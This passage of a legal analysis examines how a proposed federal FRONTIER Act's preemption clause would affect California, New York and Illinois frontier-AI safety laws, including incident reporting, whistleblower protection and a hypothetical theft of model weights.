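AI companies have argued that states do not need AI-specific statutes, because negligence, product liability and discrimination law already apply. This argument has some merit, because judges can adapt a duty of reasonable care to a new technology without defining that technology, which avoids many of the problems with terms such as "frontier model".

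The reply in Just Security is that developers contest general law when injured people sue under it. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides and violence against others. The companies respond that a chatbot is a service, not a product, so product liability does not apply, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to a chatbot for therapy. A company can consistently say that general law governs it and that it should win under that law. But if it wins because no duty exists, general law leaves the gap that worried legislators.

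The early results are mixed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including negligence, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges. Developers were still raising both defenses in other cases that spring, and no appeals court appears to have settled either question.

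If appeals courts accept the defenses, a federal law that preserved only general law would leave many injured users with claims they could not win. States could respond by extending product liability to all software, which would stay within section 9's exception but would also reach thousands of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

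## Applying the steps to the California, New York and Illinois laws

The table below shows the predicted effect of four federal regimes on seven state duties. The first regime is current law, which has no federal statute on frontier AI. The second is the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which the U.S. House of Representatives referred to two committees on July 23, 2026. The third, a federal floor, keeps that bill's duties but bars only weaker state rules. The fourth keeps the duties but deletes section 9, leaving no preemption clause. "Survives" means only that federal law would not preempt the duty. A court could still strike it down under the First Amendment.

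| State duty | No federal statute | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Federal floor | Federal duties, no preemption clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Survives: no federal law | Contested: covered subject, but perhaps not "new" | Survives: at least as strict | Survives: developers can obey both |
| Model transparency report | Survives: no federal law | Contested: covered subject, but perhaps not "new" | Survives, except perhaps for confidential releases | Survives, except perhaps for confidential releases |
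| Incident report | Survives: no federal law | Contested: covered subject, but perhaps not "new" | Contested: state laws cover fewer incidents | Contested: *Locke* on accident reports |
| Outside audit (Illinois) | Survives: no federal law | Contested: covered subject, and the duty starts only in 2028 | Survives: wider than the federal audit | Survives: developers can undergo both |
| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | Survives: no federal law | Contested, but likely to survive: not a listed subject | Survives: no federal rule to fall below | Survives: the bill does not address it |
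| Registration and fees (New York, Illinois) | Survives: no federal law | Contested: depends on whether the filing relates to risk mitigation | Survives in Illinois; contested in New York, which requires renewal less often | Contested: duplicates a federal filing |
| Penalties for false statements | Survives: no federal law | Contested: probably covered, but the least "new" | Survives: wider than the federal ban | Survives: fraud is a traditional state subject |

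Fewer state duties would be in doubt under a statute with no preemption clause than under the FRONTIER Act, because developers would have to prove conflict or field preemption. But deleting section 9 would also remove the states' best evidence that Congress did not intend to occupy the field, so a "survives" entry in the last column is less certain than one under a federal floor.

### The duties that depend on "new"

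The first four rows of the FRONTIER Act column depend mainly on how a court reads "new" in section 9. If "new" means later than the Act, which is the better reading, California's duties would survive, and New York's would be nearly as safe because they begin on January 1, 2027. Illinois's duties are at greater risk of preemption because many of the substantive ones begin only in 2028, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes.

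If "new" instead means additional to the federal duties, a court would have to compare the duties item by item. State law requires frameworks to cover ten topics, and the bill lists nine of them. The bill omits how a developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models, though it does require the framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. Illinois might keep the part of its audit that matches the federal one and lose the part that checks transparency duties.

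If "new" means the obligation did not exist until the state created it, the framework, transparency report, incident report and audit requirements would all be preempted.

### Whistleblower protection

The ban on retaliation probably falls outside section 9's three subjects, because an employee who warns the authorities is not speaking for the developer. A developer could argue that the ban concerns incident reporting in a broad sense, but that reading stretches a subject the drafters defined in detail.

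California and Illinois require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the employee who used it a monthly update on the investigation. The monthly update is easier to attack than the rest of the whistleblower protection because it is a disclosure by a developer, and section 9 covers disclosures to any "other person" about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A court could strike down the update requirement and leave the ban on retaliation in force.

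The ban would also cover fewer reports if section 9 displaced other duties. If California could no longer enforce its framework rule, an employee who reported a breach of that rule might lose protection, but one who reported a specific and substantial danger to the public would still be protected.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the sponsors' June draft included a federal ban on retaliation. The July bill does not include one. Developers might argue from this omission that Congress had decided against the protection, but under *Sprietsma*, leaving out a rule does not show that Congress wanted to stop states from having one.

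General employment law would remain in force in any case. This matters most in New York because RAISE, unlike most of the frameworks CSIS compared, has no whistleblower section. New York's labor law already protects employees in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### Penalties for false statements

Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, although the company's own tests found that it can. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, and excuse a statement only if it was reasonable and made in good faith. The federal ban in section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill covers only statements in the transparency report that accompanies a new model, and only those the developer knew were inaccurate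 or misleading, so the interview would not violate it.

Section 9 probably covers the subject of the state ban, but of all the state duties, the ban is the easiest to defend as not new. Businesses already had a duty not to deceive people before SB 53, and California could argue that the statute applied that duty to a new subject. The argument is good for lies to customers but weaker for the interview, because an ordinary consumer protection statute might not cover a statement unrelated to a sale.

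If section 9 did displace the ban, prosecutors could still use general fraud law. If the statute had no preemption clause, the state ban should survive for statements to the public. A false statement in a confidential report to the Under Secretary is different, because under *Buckman* it is a federal agency's job to police fraud against itself.

### Registration and fees

Section 9 mentions registration in its definition of outside auditing, in a passage on compliance with requirements that relate to "the mitigation of catastrophic risks". New York and Illinois could argue that a list of a company's owners does not mitigate such risks. A developer would answer that the filing exists only to support a catastrophic-risk law. It could add that the New York State Senate text, though it calls the filing a "disclosure statement", refers at one point to ownership "at the time of registration".

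Both states also divide the cost of running their programs among the large developers. If a court displaced the audit and reporting duties but kept the filing requirement, the states could charge only for the work that remained.

Without a preemption clause, a developer would argue that the state filing duplicates the federal one. The federal form would require almost the same facts, including who owns at least 5 percent of a private company. A developer could easily file both forms, so it would need to show that Congress wanted a single register, as the Supreme Court found for immigrants in *Arizona*.

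### A theft of model weights

In this hypothetical, a large developer confirms at 9 a.m. on Monday, May 1, 2028, that someone has copied the weights of its newest frontier model. Nobody has been hurt. At noon on Friday, May 5, the company learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers, that the attack injured a patient, and that more attacks are likely within hours. For the three regimes with a federal statute, we also assume that Congress passed it in mid-2027 and that the Under Secretary's reporting system is running.

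The federal deadline runs from Monday because the theft alone is enough under section 4 of the bill. The state deadlines run from Friday because the state laws treat a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

| Deadline | Who must be told | Law | When the duty falls away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. Thursday, May 4 (72 hours) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | FRONTIER Act, section 4 | If there is no federal statute |
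| Noon Saturday, May 6 (24 hours) | A law enforcement agency with jurisdiction | FRONTIER Act, section 4, and all three state laws | The federal duty, if there is no statute; the state duties, if a court displaces state incident reporting |
| Noon Monday, May 8 (72 hours) | The frontier AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE | If a court displaces state incident reporting |
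| Noon Monday, May 8 (72 hours) | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | SB 315 | If a court displaces state incident reporting |
| Saturday, May 20 (15 days) | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | If a court displaces state incident reporting, or treats California's rule as weaker than a federal floor |

The 24-hour deadline applies only if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state laws let the developer tell another suitable public safety agency instead of the FBI, but one call to the FBI should satisfy all four laws. Under the state laws, a theft is not an incident until it has hurt someone, so if the thieves had threatened the hospital on Monday, those laws would still not have required a call before Friday. The federal bill would have required one by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

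**With no federal statute**, the developer does not have to report to anyone under the frontier laws until the patient is hurt, but it must follow its own published framework. If it promised there to tell the authorities about any stolen weights, failing to report from Monday to Friday would break state law.

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Under Secretary receives the developer's report by Thursday, and state attorneys general who have opted in can receive the same report. If "new" covers only later state laws, the developer must still file all the state reports. If "new" also covers existing state laws, the state duties no longer apply, and the developer can amend its federal report when it learns of the injury.

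**Under a floor**, the federal report is still due on Thursday. All three state laws cover fewer thefts than the federal bill. New York and Illinois allow the same 72 hours, and California allows more. A court that compared individual duties might hold that the federal rule displaces all three. If it asked only whether a state law excuses something federal law requires, all three would remain in force, because the developer must still file the federal report.

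**With no preemption clause**, the developer would cite *Locke* and the states would cite the presumption against preemption. Until a court decides, the sensible course is to file everywhere, since a missed report could cost a large developer $1 million in California and a confidential report costs little to send. The federal deadline is the most expensive to miss because the bill treats each day as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million.

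The states' provisions for accepting federal compliance could change these dates. If New York has designated the federal reporting rules and the developer has chosen to follow them, the developer must send New York a copy of each federal report when it files the original. New York would then learn of the theft by Thursday, before anyone is hurt. By choosing the federal standard, the developer takes on a broader duty than the state would otherwise impose.

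### How a developer would bring a challenge

Suppose Congress passes the July bill in 2027 and a developer wants a court to rule, before the Illinois audit duty begins, that section 9 preempts it.

The Supremacy Clause does not itself give the developer a right to sue. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), companies that cared for people with disabilities argued that the Clause entitled them to sue Idaho officials over Medicaid payments that they said were lower than federal law required. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Scalia wrote that the Clause governs what courts do when state and federal law clash, but "certainly does not create a cause of action". If it did, Congress could not leave enforcement of a federal law to federal officials.

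The developer would rely instead on the power of federal courts to stop state officers from violating federal law. States are generally immune from private suits in federal court, but in *Ex parte Young* (1908) the Supreme Court allowed a suit against Minnesota's attorney general to stop him from enforcing railroad rates that the railroads' shareholders said were unconstitutional. A developer can use the same kind of suit to block future enforcement, but not to recover money it has already spent on compliance.

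Congress can bar these suits, and the Court held in *Armstrong* that it had done so in the Medicaid statute, because the statute let federal officials withhold money from a state that broke the rules and its standard for payments was too vague for judges to apply. Illinois could try a similar argument. Section 8 of the bill expressly lets developers sue over unauthorized federal action against their models, while section 9 has no similar provision for suits over state laws. The argument would probably fail, because the bill provides no other way to enforce section 9 and judges routinely interpret preemption clauses.

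The developer has to sue an officer who can enforce the duty it objects to. For the audit, that is the Illinois attorney general, because nobody else can sue for the penalty. For the ownership filings, it is the head of the agency that collects them. In California, employees can bring their own retaliation suits, so an injunction against the attorney general would not stop a fired safety researcher from suing. The developer would have to raise preemption as a defense in that case, which a defendant can always do despite *Armstrong*'s limits on plaintiffs.

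Besides developers, the United States can sue a state directly, as it did in *Arizona*, and a trade association can sue for its members, as the tanker operators' association did in *Locke*.

Under *Younger v. Harris* (1971) and later cases, once a state has begun its own enforcement case, a federal court will often stay out and let the state's judges decide the preemption defense. A developer that prefers a federal judge should therefore sue before it breaks the state rule. It would need to show a credible threat of enforcement, which should be easy for a company that the statute plainly covers.

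A lawsuit can take years, so the developer would probably ask for a preliminary injunction to block the duty in the meantime. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it must show that:

- it is likely to win;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships favors it; and
- the order is in the public interest.

The likelihood of winning would depend mostly on how the court interprets "new", and a close question of interpretation is a poor basis for an injunction. Irreparable harm would vary by duty. A company that has to publish a risk assessment can't make it secret again if it wins later. The cost of an audit is less serious, but some courts treat such costs as irreparable because the state's immunity prevents the company from recovering them. Filing a short confidential report with a state office would be hard to call irreparable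 harm. Delay also counts against a plaintiff, as xAI found in Minnesota.

A victory might help only the company that won it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone, including non-parties. That case concerned a presidential order, but its reasoning about the powers of federal courts applies to state laws too. A developer would also normally have to sue separately in each state. Appeals would go to the Ninth Circuit for California, the Second for New York and the Seventh for Illinois. The three circuits could therefore interpret "new" differently until the Supreme Court took a case.

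### What happens to the rest of a state law

If a court finds one duty preempted, it then asks whether the rest of the act can stand without it. State law governs that question, even in federal court. If part of California's SB 53 is invalid, the act provides that the rest stays in force so far as it can work alone. New York's amending act confines a ruling to the clause or section directly involved. A general Illinois statute makes the parts of an act severable unless the act provides otherwise.

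These provisions make it very unlikely that a state would lose its whole law because section 9 displaced one duty. California courts also ask whether they can remove the invalid part cleanly, whether the remainder works without it and whether the legislature would have wanted the remainder alone. The Illinois law without its audit requirement would easily pass such a test, since it would closely resemble California's law.

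Removing the framework duty would do more damage, because other duties refer to it. Large developers have to summarize the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks. The Illinois auditor would have only the transparency rules left to check.

The states might still be able to enforce frameworks. All three laws define a frontier AI framework simply as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and they penalize a large developer that fails to follow "its own" framework. A state could argue that this includes the framework that federal law made the company publish. The developer would reply that the state was in effect enforcing the federal duty. That argument might fail, since *Lohr* lets states enforce duties that match federal ones.

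Cities probably could not fill a gap left by preemption. SB 53 bars local governments from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois General Assembly made the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state. A court could hold the state duties preempted and still leave those bars in place. Section 9 also applies to local governments.

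### Common errors

- **Treating a policy statement as law.** The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy would not by itself excuse a developer from obeying state law. The opposite mistake is also common. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a position that is right about the executive branch's efforts so far but too broad as a general rule, since an authorized, binding regulation can displace state law.
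- **Assuming that overlap is conflict.** A developer that has to report the same theft to Washington and Albany can do both. Overlap matters if an express clause covers the subject or Congress has occupied the field.
- **Reading a sponsor's summary as the statute.** The bill never names the three state laws that the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives as targets. The summary also refers to "the governance functions the Act occupies". That sounds like field preemption, but the word "occupies" does not appear in section 9.
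- **Using an old version.** The comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum covers the June draft, which required no ownership filing, whereas the July bill requires one every year. The current text of RAISE is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).
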